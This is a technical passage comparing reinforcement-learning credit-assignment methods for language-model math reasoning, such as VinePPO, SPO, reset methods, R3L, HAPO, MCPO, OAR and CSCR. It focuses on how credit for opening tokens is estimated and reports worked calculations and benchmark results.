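That noise is most of the problem for openers. In the earlier example of "To" and "Let", the push on "To" from one group of eight had a standard deviation about twenty times its average. If we knew the exact values, the standard deviation would fall to about the size of the average push, and random drift would be much weaker. Exact values would not make the policy keep both openers, though, because "To" is slightly better.

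### Measuring values with continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated these values by sampling. Their method relies on a convenient property of text. A language model can resume from any point in an answer if we feed the text up to that point back in, whereas most reinforcement-learning environments can only restart from the beginning. For each prefix $s_t$, they sample $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ and average their rewards:

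$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 1 and the reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, so the advantage is the difference in values defined above. The final step uses the answer's actual reward.

VinePPO splits GSM8K answers into steps at line breaks and MATH answers mostly at punctuation. Every token in a step gets that step's credit, so the first token's credit is the value after the first line or clause minus the value of the prompt. This is still broadcast credit, but over a much shorter stretch of text. In a first line such as "Let x be the number of apples", the word "Let" gets the same credit as the words that choose the unknown.

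For an answer with eight steps, VinePPO samples 63 extra continuations by default, nine from each of the seven boundaries between steps. It uses them only to estimate values. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for RhoMath 1.1B and up to twice as long for DeepSeekMath 7B. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO needed on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger. It also had higher test accuracy than GRPO with both models on both GSM8K and MATH.

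Nine continuations are far too few to measure an opener's credit. In the five-step example, the opener's true credit is 0.01, but the estimate would have a standard error of 0.23. GRPO's credit for the same opener, in a group of eight, has a standard deviation of about 0.52 before normalisation, so the estimate is less than half as noisy, but it is still mostly noise. It would take about 19,000 continuations from each of the two prefixes for a credit of 0.01 to be two standard errors above zero. Larger credits are easier to detect, such as the correction's +0.40, which has a standard error of 0.18.

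With one continuation per prefix, the error for the opener would be 0.69, worse than GRPO's. This fits Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved as they raised the number of continuations from one to three to nine.

VinePPO also compared its estimates with success rates from 256 continuations. The estimates were least accurate early in an answer, where the outcome is least settled, and improved towards the end. PPO's critic showed the opposite pattern. Between 70 and 90 percent of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the 256-continuation rate, but estimates from nine continuations can be this accurate only if most of the prefixes have values close to 0 or 1. If the true value is 0.60, as for the prompt in our example, an estimate from nine continuations comes that close only a quarter of the time.

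Most reasoning steps made little or no difference to the chance of success. Giving every token the same credit therefore over-credits many parts of a correct answer, including the opening.

Zhang points out that sampling from a restored prefix measures a causal effect only if the experimenter restores everything that affects the outcome. For a written mathematical answer, restoring the text is nearly enough. Feeding the text back in doesn't reproduce the model's exact internal state, which can add noise, but researchers can measure that noise by repeating identical branches. If an agent has edited files or changed a database, the experimenter has to restore those as well.

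### Cutting where the model was unsure

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cuts answers less often. SPO-chain, the version for short answers, ends a segment after every five cutpoints, which are tokens that the policy had given a probability below 0.9. It samples nine continuations at each boundary. Guo, Xu and colleagues reason that the chance of success can hardly change while the model writes tokens it was almost certain to write. In one of their examples, the model should have multiplied 24 maple trees by $300 but wrote 600 times 300, and it was unsure about the digit 6.

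SPO-chain then applies a probability mask so only the cutpoints receive the segment's credit. If the first token's probability was below 0.9, it shares the first segment's credit with the other cutpoints in that segment. If a model nearly always begins with "To", that word gets no direct credit.

Masking the more likely opener should do little to slow narrowing. Suppose "To" has probability 0.95 and "Let" 0.05, and we know their values exactly. Masking "To" still leaves 95 percent of the expected push toward one opener over the other, because that share comes from rollouts that begin with "Let".

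With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, Guo and colleagues measured the effects of the segments and the mask separately. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Credit | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| One result for the whole answer (GRPO) | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Value differences between segments (SPO-chain) | 55.0 | 56.7 |

SPO-chain beat ordinary GRPO by 11.0 points. Adding the mask alone improved GRPO by 7.9 points without any extra continuations, so dividing the credit adds 3.1 points when both methods use the mask. Restricting updates to uncertain tokens and measuring values seem to solve much the same problem, perhaps because both stop training on tokens that had no real alternative.

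Cutting an answer after every two cutpoints was only slightly better than cutting after every five, while cutting after every hundred was much worse. Giving credit separately to parts of an answer seems to matter much more than isolating single tokens, including the first.

### Sharing continuations in a tree

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard their continuations after counting the successes. For long answers, Guo and colleagues propose SPO-tree, which also trains on them. In the version they tested most, the model:

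1. writes six beginnings of fixed length from the prompt;
2. continues each beginning with six second segments of the same length;
3. finishes each of the resulting 36 prefixes six times, which gives 216 complete answers.

A segment's value is the average result of all the answers that pass through it. Its credit is that value minus the average value of the six segments with the same parent. This second average estimates the parent's value, so the credit is again the value after a step minus the value before it.

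This method compares openings more directly than the others here. It scores each opening using 36 finished answers and compares it with five other openings for the same prompt. The error in an opening's value would be about 0.08 if the 36 results were independent, but it is somewhat larger because groups of six share a second segment. Prefix trees also form by chance in GRPO, but their branches contain unequal numbers of answers, often only one.

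The beginnings in the tree can still share a first token, because the policy samples them as usual. If "To" has probability 0.9, all six beginnings start with it 53 percent of the time. The comparison is then only between the texts that follow "To", and the updates to the probability of "To" cancel out.

Each beginning was 30 tokens long for GSM8K but 600 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 600 tokens is enough to choose a method and make a mistake. Because answers share these segments, the tree would take about 208,000 tokens if every answer ran to 2,048 tokens, compared with 442,000 for 216 separate answers. But the GRPO run in this comparison sampled only eight answers per question, which is at most about 16,000 tokens. SPO-tree makes up for the difference by sampling fewer questions at a time and spreading each question's answers over several rounds of training.

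Guo and colleagues trained the reasoning model with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000, and tested it on MATH-500 with three limits. Accuracy is in percent.

| Limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8, or four problems out of 500, when the length limit is long enough for the model to finish. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, both models solved ten at the longest limit. SPO-tree therefore seems to have taught the model mainly to reach its answers sooner. Better credit assignment could have that effect, since steps that don't raise the chance of success no longer receive credit. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because only SPO-tree used the probability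 mask.

*TreeRL* (2025) also samples answers as a tree and uses the tree to assign credit to each step. This takes the same amount of inference compute as sampling separate answers. The paper attributes its gains partly to the step-by-step credit and partly to the search, which finds more varied and more successful answers.

### Going back to the mistake

Measuring values throughout an answer uses many continuations on steps that hardly matter. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead goes back to one point in a failed answer. The model writes its reasoning as a series of marked thoughts. The algorithm picks one, keeps the thoughts before it, and samples four new endings. It compares these only with one another and masks their shared prefix, so the update applies only to the new text.

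In one version, the algorithm picks the thought at random. In the other, called Self-Reset Policy Optimization, the model reads its failed answer and identifies the first wrong thought. In theory, choosing carefully reduces the number of full samples needed. If only a tenth of the points in an answer leave real room for improvement, a learner that recognises them perfectly needs about a hundredth as many full samples for its guarantee.

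Both versions also sample four ordinary answers from the prompt and train on them with GRPO, so the opening still gets broadcast credit, but from four answers instead of eight. If the reset goes back to the first thought, the new group starts from the prompt, and the opening gets credit from that group too.

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems with a budget of about eight answers per prompt, and tested them on ten benchmarks. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as mean accuracy over three training runs, in percent:

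| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree | Random reset | Self-chosen reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 | 71.7 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 29.0 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

None of these methods improved on the original model at olympiad mathematics, the kind of problem used in training. Resets improved results on science and commonsense questions, but some of these gains vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for self-chosen resets on physics. More precise credit on olympiad problems would not obviously help most with other subjects, so the models may have learned something more general, such as how to work within the step-by-step format.

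The choice of reset point seems to matter. With the other model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, random resets did worse than GRPO on the last three benchmarks in the table, while self-chosen resets did better by 2.5, 4.6 and 12.2 points. SPO-tree did not consistently beat GRPO on either model, which suggests a tree needs far more than eight answers per prompt to be worthwhile.

On LiveCodeBench programming problems, self-chosen resets reached a given pass rate in one-half to one-third as many training steps as GRPO. They generated 8 percent more tokens but took 51 percent more training time, because the model has to find the mistake before writing new endings. About half of the resets returned to a point before the first error, according to Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. At least one of the four endings succeeded after 28.7 percent of these resets, compared with 16.3 percent when the prefix already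 contained the error. In 65 to 88 percent of reset groups, depending on the stage of training, all four endings had the same result, so the model learned nothing from them.

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more help with the retry. The model makes four attempts, reviews each one, and identifies the pivot, the turn where the attempt first went wrong. It then retries from the pivot using advice it wrote, which is left out of the training text. Training masks everything before the pivot in both the attempt and the retry, so the opening gets no credit unless the pivot is the first turn.

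The method uses the same number of samples as GRPO but adds a review of each attempt. On multi-step tasks, starting partway through reduced the number of generated turns by 28 to 34 percent. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 89.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 84.6 percent for GRPO, and 65.8 percent on MATH-500, compared with 57.2 percent.

The mask contributes very little of R3L's gain, and the retries contribute much more. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, R3L reached 72.1 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 47.4 percent for GRPO. Removing the mask lowered R3L's accuracy only to 70.6 percent. Across nine benchmarks, removing it lowered eight scores by up to 1.5 points and left one unchanged.

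Part of the mask's benefit may also come from removing excess credit that R3L itself gives to shared openings. R3L gives every attempt with the group's highest reward an advantage of 3 so that rare successes have more influence. If two of eight attempts succeed and all eight begin the same way, the pushes on the shared opening add up to 2 × 3 − 6 × 0.577 = +2.54, whereas in GRPO they cancel.

### Does masking a shared prefix lose anything?

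Shi and colleagues justify the mask by arguing that a prefix shared by two attempts provides no information about which attempt was better. That is correct for comparing the attempts. Suppose we return to the point just after the setup in the five-step example and sample four new endings, three of which succeed. All four share the opener and the setup, so neither can be the reason only one failed. If the four count equally in a single update, their effects on the prefix cancel, and the mask removes only the effect that would remain if the weights were unequal.

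However, the four endings do provide information about the prefix. The model normally solves this problem 60 percent of the time, so three successes out of four is weak evidence that the setup was a good step. VinePPO and SPO use this kind of evidence to give the setup its +0.24, but a method that masks the prefix and compares only the endings discards it. The model learns to continue better from this setup without learning to choose it more often. If a different setup led to success only 40 percent of the time, the masked groups would not directly train the model to prefer the better one.

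Removing the mask and comparing the endings with the prompt's average would cause a different error. The prefixes come from failed attempts, and many already contain a mistake. At the start of training in Samanta and colleagues' programming run, only 3.9 percent of the endings written after a reset passed, a lower rate than for fresh answers. Applying that result to the whole prefix would penalize the opener for later mistakes. To credit the opener properly, we need the value just after it as well as at the reset point, which takes more continuations.

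The ordinary answers in Samanta and colleagues' method are a reasonable compromise, because they keep training the opening while the resets train later steps. R3L has no separate group of ordinary answers, and the openings of its masked attempts get no direct training. This probably does no harm when the opener is neutral, as Kim and No found when they set the first token's loss to zero. It could do a lot of harm in a base model like Olmo-3-7B, where most of the improvement from GRPO came from learning to begin with words like "Okay".

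Masking the opening only in failed rollouts would be worse than masking it in every rollout. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no new continuations. If a rollout never reaches a correct answer, the method assigns no credit or penalty to the text before the first stated answer. The opening is then rewarded in correct rollouts but not penalized in these wrong ones, so the credit for a shared opening no longer cancels.

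### Crediting a first draft and its revision

When a model writes a draft and then revises it, the draft is like the opening of an answer, because its value depends on what the model can make of it afterwards. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) trained a model to reproduce images by writing programs in TikZ, a language for drawing figures. The model writes a program, receives either the resulting picture or a notice that the program failed, and then writes a revised program. Each program gets a score for how closely its picture resembles the target, or zero if it produces no picture.

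Let $S_0$ be the draft's score and $S_1$ the revision's. The draft gets credit for the final result, $S_1$, and the revision gets credit for the improvement, $S_1 - S_0$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each. If a draft scores 0.3 and its revision 0.7, the draft's credit before that subtraction is 0.7 and the revision's is 0.4. If the draft scores 0.6 and its revision 0.7, the draft's credit is still 0.7, but the revision's is only 0.1. Crediting drafts with the improvement would favour bad drafts that leave plenty to fix.

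The draft's credit still includes the luck of the revision, just as an opener's broadcast credit includes the luck of everything after it. The revision's credit is close to a difference in values, with the draft's score used as an estimate of the expected final score. The estimate works well here because revisions change the score little on average, from 0.538 to 0.545 after training.

Trained this way, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct produced a working picture on the first try for 92.70 percent of 945 test images, compared with 88.25 percent after the same number of additional steps of ordinary GRPO. Tian and colleagues' method also trained the model on a revision for every draft, so the model had more text to learn from at each step.

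They then tried giving the draft credit only for its own score. Drafts were slightly more likely to work midway through training, but revising them brought almost no improvement. Evidently, a draft that scores well by itself is not always the best one to revise.

When the revision got credit for the final score instead of the improvement, training broke down after about 25 steps, and the programs became so long that most of them failed. In theory, this change should not alter the average update, because the draft's score is fixed before the model writes the revision. But it reversed the sign of the credit for 37.2 percent of the revisions in a sample of 8,000. Both runs that used the final score broke down, but they covered only one task, so they only suggest that noisy credit can ruin training even when it is correct on average.

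## Can credit be divided without generating extra continuations?

Credit can be divided without generating extra continuations, but only with rough estimates. Several methods estimate each token's share of the credit from answers already sampled for training, which takes much less computation than generating many continuations from points inside each answer. They base the estimate on how uncertain the model was about the token, how the token relates to the final result, or a critic's prediction of success. Each method beat GRPO on mathematics problems, but their effects on the credit given to an answer's opening differ widely. Of the five methods below, two change that credit only slightly, one can triple it in a right answer, and the other two may remove most of it.

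### Uncertainty as a ceiling on credit

If a model was almost certain to write a token, it had hardly any choice to reward or penalize. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, turned this idea into a bound. They ask how much a token's probability changes once we know the result $r$. For a first token $f$ and a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(f \mid x, r=1)}{\pi(f \mid x)} = \frac{V(f)}{V(x)}$$

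In the earlier example, "To" begins 90 percent of all answers and 90.2 percent of correct ones, so the ratio is about 1.002. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over tokens and results gives their mutual information, which measures how much a token tells us about the result:

$$I(f; r \mid x) = H(f \mid x) - H(f \mid x, r) \le H(f \mid x)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and the subtracted term is the uncertainty that remains about the token once we know the result. That term can't be negative, so the information can't exceed the entropy.

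By this standard, broadcast credit over-credits near-certain tokens, because GRPO gives them the same advantage as uncertain ones. The effect is smaller than the equal advantages suggest, because the softmax gradient already shrinks those tokens' updates. A success raises the score of a token with probability 0.99 by only 1 percent of the advantage.

He and colleagues stress that the bound is only a ceiling, so an uncertain token may still deserve little credit. In the example of "To" and "Let", the first token has an entropy of 0.33 nats but carries only 0.00016 nats of information about the result, about 1/2,000 of the ceiling. The model could start with either word, but the choice hardly affects whether it solves the problem.

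Most of the uncertainty in a long answer must also be unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The information that all the tokens provide about the result adds up to the initial uncertainty about it, which is at most 0.69 nats if the result is either right or wrong. A 1,000-token answer that averages 0.1 nats of entropy per token has 100 nats in total, so less than 1 percent of its entropy can concern correctness.

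Low entropy can also be misleading, because the bound applies to the average over all the tokens the model might have written at that point. Suppose a base model begins 99 percent of its answers with a word that leads to success 42 percent of the time, and the rest with "Okay", which leads to success 78 percent of the time. The entropy is only 0.06 nats, but the correct credit for "Okay" is +0.36.

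### Giving uncertain tokens more credit

He and colleagues tested which tokens are worth training on by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one kind at a time. They separated tokens with above-average entropy (uncertain tokens) from the rest (confident tokens), and right answers from wrong ones. Training on the confident tokens of right answers took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024 as training on the uncertain ones. Training on those confident tokens also reduced the variety of the model's answers so much that the original model did better when both had 256 attempts per problem.

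This fits the worry about narrowing, since very common openers are among those confident tokens. But the experiment grouped tokens by entropy, not position, so it can't show how much the openers contributed. Confident tokens also produce smaller gradients, which may explain part of the slower progress.

Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO) makes a gentler change. It measures how many standard deviations a token's entropy is above or below the group's average and limits that number to half the size of the advantage. It then multiplies the number by 0.2 and strengthens or weakens the advantage by the result, so no token's credit can change by more than 10 percent. In the group of eight, the opener of a correct answer would get between 0.52 and 0.64 instead of 0.577.

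That is far too small a change to correct the credit in a single rollout, where the usual first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets about 17 times the credit it should. HAPO would probably also change the credit in the wrong direction. The model's most likely first token has an average probability of only 0.653, so the first token's entropy is likely to be above average, and HAPO would increase its credit. "Let", "given" and "need" were among the high-entropy words that He and colleagues found in answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

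The average update to an opener should have roughly the same direction under HAPO as under GRPO. All rollouts in a group have the same entropy at the first token, so HAPO scales the rewards and penalties there by similar proportions.

On six mathematics benchmarks, HAPO averaged 48.6 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 43.8 for GRPO, and 57.0 percent with DeepScaleR-1.5B, compared with 53.9. However, other researchers had trained and released the larger GRPO model. DAPO, whose training settings are closer to HAPO's, scored 47.2 and 55.1, so HAPO's gains over it were 1.4 and 1.9 points. With a multiplier of 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.2, HAPO scored 47.3 and 47.1 with the larger model, about the same as DAPO.

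### Close calls between two tokens

Entropy can be high even when one token is much more likely than any other, if many unlikely tokens share the remaining probability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore used the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Their method, Margin-Credit Policy Optimization (MCPO), treats a token as certain if the gap is 0.9 or more and as uncertain if it is 0.3 or less. Within one answer, an uncertain token can get up to four times the reward of a certain token if the advantage is positive, but as little as a quarter of the penalty if it is negative. The average credit in each answer stays the same.

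For three tokens with gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, the shares of a positive advantage are 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71. With a negative advantage, the order reverses, so the most certain token, with a gap of 0.98, receives the largest penalty.

MCPO can greatly increase the credit for an opener that right and wrong answers share. Suppose "To" has probability 0.65 and "Let" 0.35, which makes the first token a close call, and suppose a tenth of the tokens in every answer are equally uncertain and the rest certain. The first token then gets 3.08 times the advantage in a right answer and 0.27 times in a wrong one. If all eight rollouts begin with "To" and four are right, with advantages of +1 and −1, the pushes on "To" add up to

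$$4 \times 3.08 - 4 \times 0.27 = +11.2$$

GRPO's pushes would cancel, while training on only the right answers would give +4. As in the earlier case, the extra credit adds to random drift but does not, on average, favour either of two equally good openers.

Even so, answers did not become less varied in the experiments. With MiniCPM5-2B-Base, MCPO raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 29.4 to 36.0 percent over five sets of training problems, and raised the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts from 58.1 to 71.9 percent. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy rose by 4.75 points over three sets.

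Answer length may explain much of this. MCPO's answers were two to three times as long as GRPO's, and accuracy and length rose closely together across the ten MiniCPM runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that penalizing close calls less may preserve the points where the model starts new steps of reasoning, but they did not test MCPO against entropy-based or random weights. They also did not measure credit by position.

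### Altering a token to see whether the answer changes

A more direct approach tests whether the final answer depends on a given token. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced one token of a finished solution with a blank, kept the rest of the text, and measured how far the model's probabilities for the final answer shifted. This requires an extra pass through the model for each token but doesn't generate new text. A version that needs less compute adds a little noise to the model's representations of all the tokens and uses a gradient to estimate each token's influence.

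Outcome-grounded Advantage Reshaping (OAR) scales the influence scores in each answer to a range of 0 to 1. It reduces the credit of tokens that score below a threshold, to zero for the least influential token, and increases the credit of those that score above it. It then rescales the weights so that they average 1.

An opener like "To" would probably get very little credit, because if we blank it out but leave the whole derivation in place, the model can still get the answer from the later text. Kim and No masked the first token in much the same way, and it did no visible harm.

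But OAR would probably do the same to an opener that matters. An opener affects the result mainly by changing what the model writes next, and OAR holds that text fixed. In the reasoning models that Liu, Yan and colleagues studied, for example, "Okay" helped by leading to longer reasoning. With that reasoning held fixed, blanking out "Okay" might hardly change the answer.

Influence also doesn't distinguish tokens that help the answer from tokens that hurt it. A mistake that the model later corrects could strongly affect the answer, and OAR would then increase the mistake's reward because the answer was right.

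To check the scores, Li and colleagues took 500 answers, replaced tokens with the model's second choice, and had the model rewrite the rest. They counted a token as critical if replacing it made a right answer wrong. This test does include the token's effect on later text. Both versions of OAR found more of the critical tokens than entropy did, but the comparison did not separate tokens by position, so it can't show how well OAR scores opening tokens.

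The training comparison included a control with random weights. The table gives average percentage scores on mathematics benchmarks. For the first two models, the averages combine accuracy per attempt with the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.

| Weights on tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
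| Based on entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR, gradient version | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR, masking version | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

Random weights did not help, so OAR's gain of about two points seems to depend on which tokens get the credit. The gradient version achieved most of that gain and made model updates take 1.4 times as long, while masking made them take 4.2 times as long.

Withholding credit from more tokens made the results worse. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.1 percent with a threshold of 0.3, 74.2 percent with 0.7, and 70.1 percent when OAR only reduced credit, compared with 75.8 percent under GRPO. Training evidently works better when low-influence tokens keep some of their credit, but these results don't show whether that is true of openers.

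### Revealing the result to see whether the token changes

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) reverses the experiment. It keeps the whole answer fixed, tells the model that the solution is right or wrong, and measures how the probability of each token changes.

If the model updated on this news according to Bayes' rule, the two changes would be in opposite directions. In our example, the probability of "To" would rise slightly after good news and fall after bad news. The changes would then show how much credit each token deserved.

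The model did not respond that way. Across 400 answers, 8 to 10 percent of tokens changed clearly under both messages, and 91 to 96 percent of those changed in the same direction. The tokens that changed most were words that other wording could easily replace, such as "But", "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical operators changed little. The extra message seems mostly to have changed how the model would phrase its answer.

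In one test, He, Wu and Wang treated these changes as credit. They revealed the correct answer to the model and used the direction of each large change, instead of the verifier's result, to decide whether to reward or penalize the token. Training collapsed within about 30 updates, and the model began repeating words like "the" and "but".

Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), uses only the size of the change. It reduces a sensitive token's credit by up to 20 percent, then rescales the credit in each answer to preserve the average. "Let" would typically lose some credit, but at most a fifth. However, the results for "Let" cover the whole answer, and He, Wu and Wang did not report how sensitive first tokens are.

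OAR and CSCR can both reduce the credit given to "Let". OAR does so if the answer stays the same without the word, and CSCR does so if the word depends on what the model has been told about the result. The table shows what we expect for three kinds of token, based on how the methods work and the words the papers list.

| Token | HAPO | OAR | CSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" at the start of a step | More credit | Less, if the later text settles the answer | Less |
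| A predictable comma | Less | Less | Slightly more, after rescaling |
| A digit that the answer depends on | Less, if the model was sure of it | More | Slightly more, after rescaling |

HAPO and CSCR would therefore adjust the credit for "Let" in opposite directions, yet both outperformed GRPO. So a gain in overall accuracy is weak evidence that a method credits any particular word correctly.

After 300 training steps, CSCR averaged 53.7 percent accuracy on five competition benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 49.0 for GRPO, and 73.3 percent with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.2. Giving sensitive tokens up to 20 percent more credit also improved on GRPO, but by less than reducing their credit did. When He, Wu and Wang allowed reductions of 50 or 100 percent, training collapsed. These results make it hard to conclude that sensitive tokens had too much credit to begin with. Testing random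 weights of the same size would help show whether mild reweighting alone is enough to produce the gains.

### Predicting success from other answers to the same problem

A step's credit is the change it makes in the chance of success. A critic can estimate that chance without generating new continuations, but the critics used in PPO often estimate it badly. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave their critic the unfinished answer along with other complete answers to the same problem, each marked right or wrong. These show what a correct result looks like and how the current model tends to approach the problem.

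Manvi and colleagues trained the critic, a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, on problems with 32 sampled answers each. At any point in an answer, the critic predicts the probability that the answer will be correct, and training compares this prediction with the actual result. The critic's context must leave out the answer being evaluated. When the researchers included that answer and its result, the critic predicted that result at every token, so its predictions no longer distinguished good steps from bad ones.

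Each doubling of the number of example answers in the context reduced the prediction loss by about 10 percent, so each added answer helped less than the one before.

This is the only one of these methods with measurements by position. Manvi and colleagues chose nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 answers and compared the critic's predictions with success rates from eight continuations. The table gives the squared error.

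| Part of the answer | Critic without other answers | Critic with other answers |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The extra context more than halved the error in every part of the answer. But the squared error in the first third was still 0.08, which corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points, and the measurements don't isolate the first token. Some of that error comes from using only eight continuations, and any error shared by the predictions before and after a token cancels when we subtract them. Still, an opener like "To" deserves only 0.2 points of credit in our example.

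The other answers contain little information about such a small difference. If there are 31 of them and a tenth begin with "Let", that is only about three answers. The measured gap between the two openers would have a standard error of about 21 points, while the true gap is 2. The critic would have to learn the effect of openers from many other problems.

A critic's errors can also do more lasting harm than GRPO's noise. If the critic always slightly overrates answers that begin with "To", every such answer gets the same undeserved credit, and averaging over more samples won't remove it.

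To test the critic in training, Manvi and colleagues used PPO on 1,024 answers with two settings of $\lambda$. At 0, each token's credit is only the immediate change in the critic's prediction, while at 0.99 later changes count too. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
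| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| Critic with other answers, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| Critic with other answers, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

The new critic helped a lot when training relied on it for each token's credit, but hardly at all when training spread the credit over later changes. The ordinary critic was too inaccurate to rely on for each token's credit. This is good evidence that dividing credit within an answer can help, but the gain could come from any part of the answer.

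The comparison with GRPO is also uneven. The critic learned from 32 answers to every problem in a large existing dataset, while GRPO used only its 1,024 answers. Another baseline used the existing dataset too and reached only 13.0 percent on AIME 2025, but it trained the model only on the correct answers.

Manvi and colleagues computed the critic's predictions once, before training the policy, and tested only one model. In a longer run, the value of an opening would change as the policy got better at continuing from it, so the critic would have to be updated on new answers to stay accurate.
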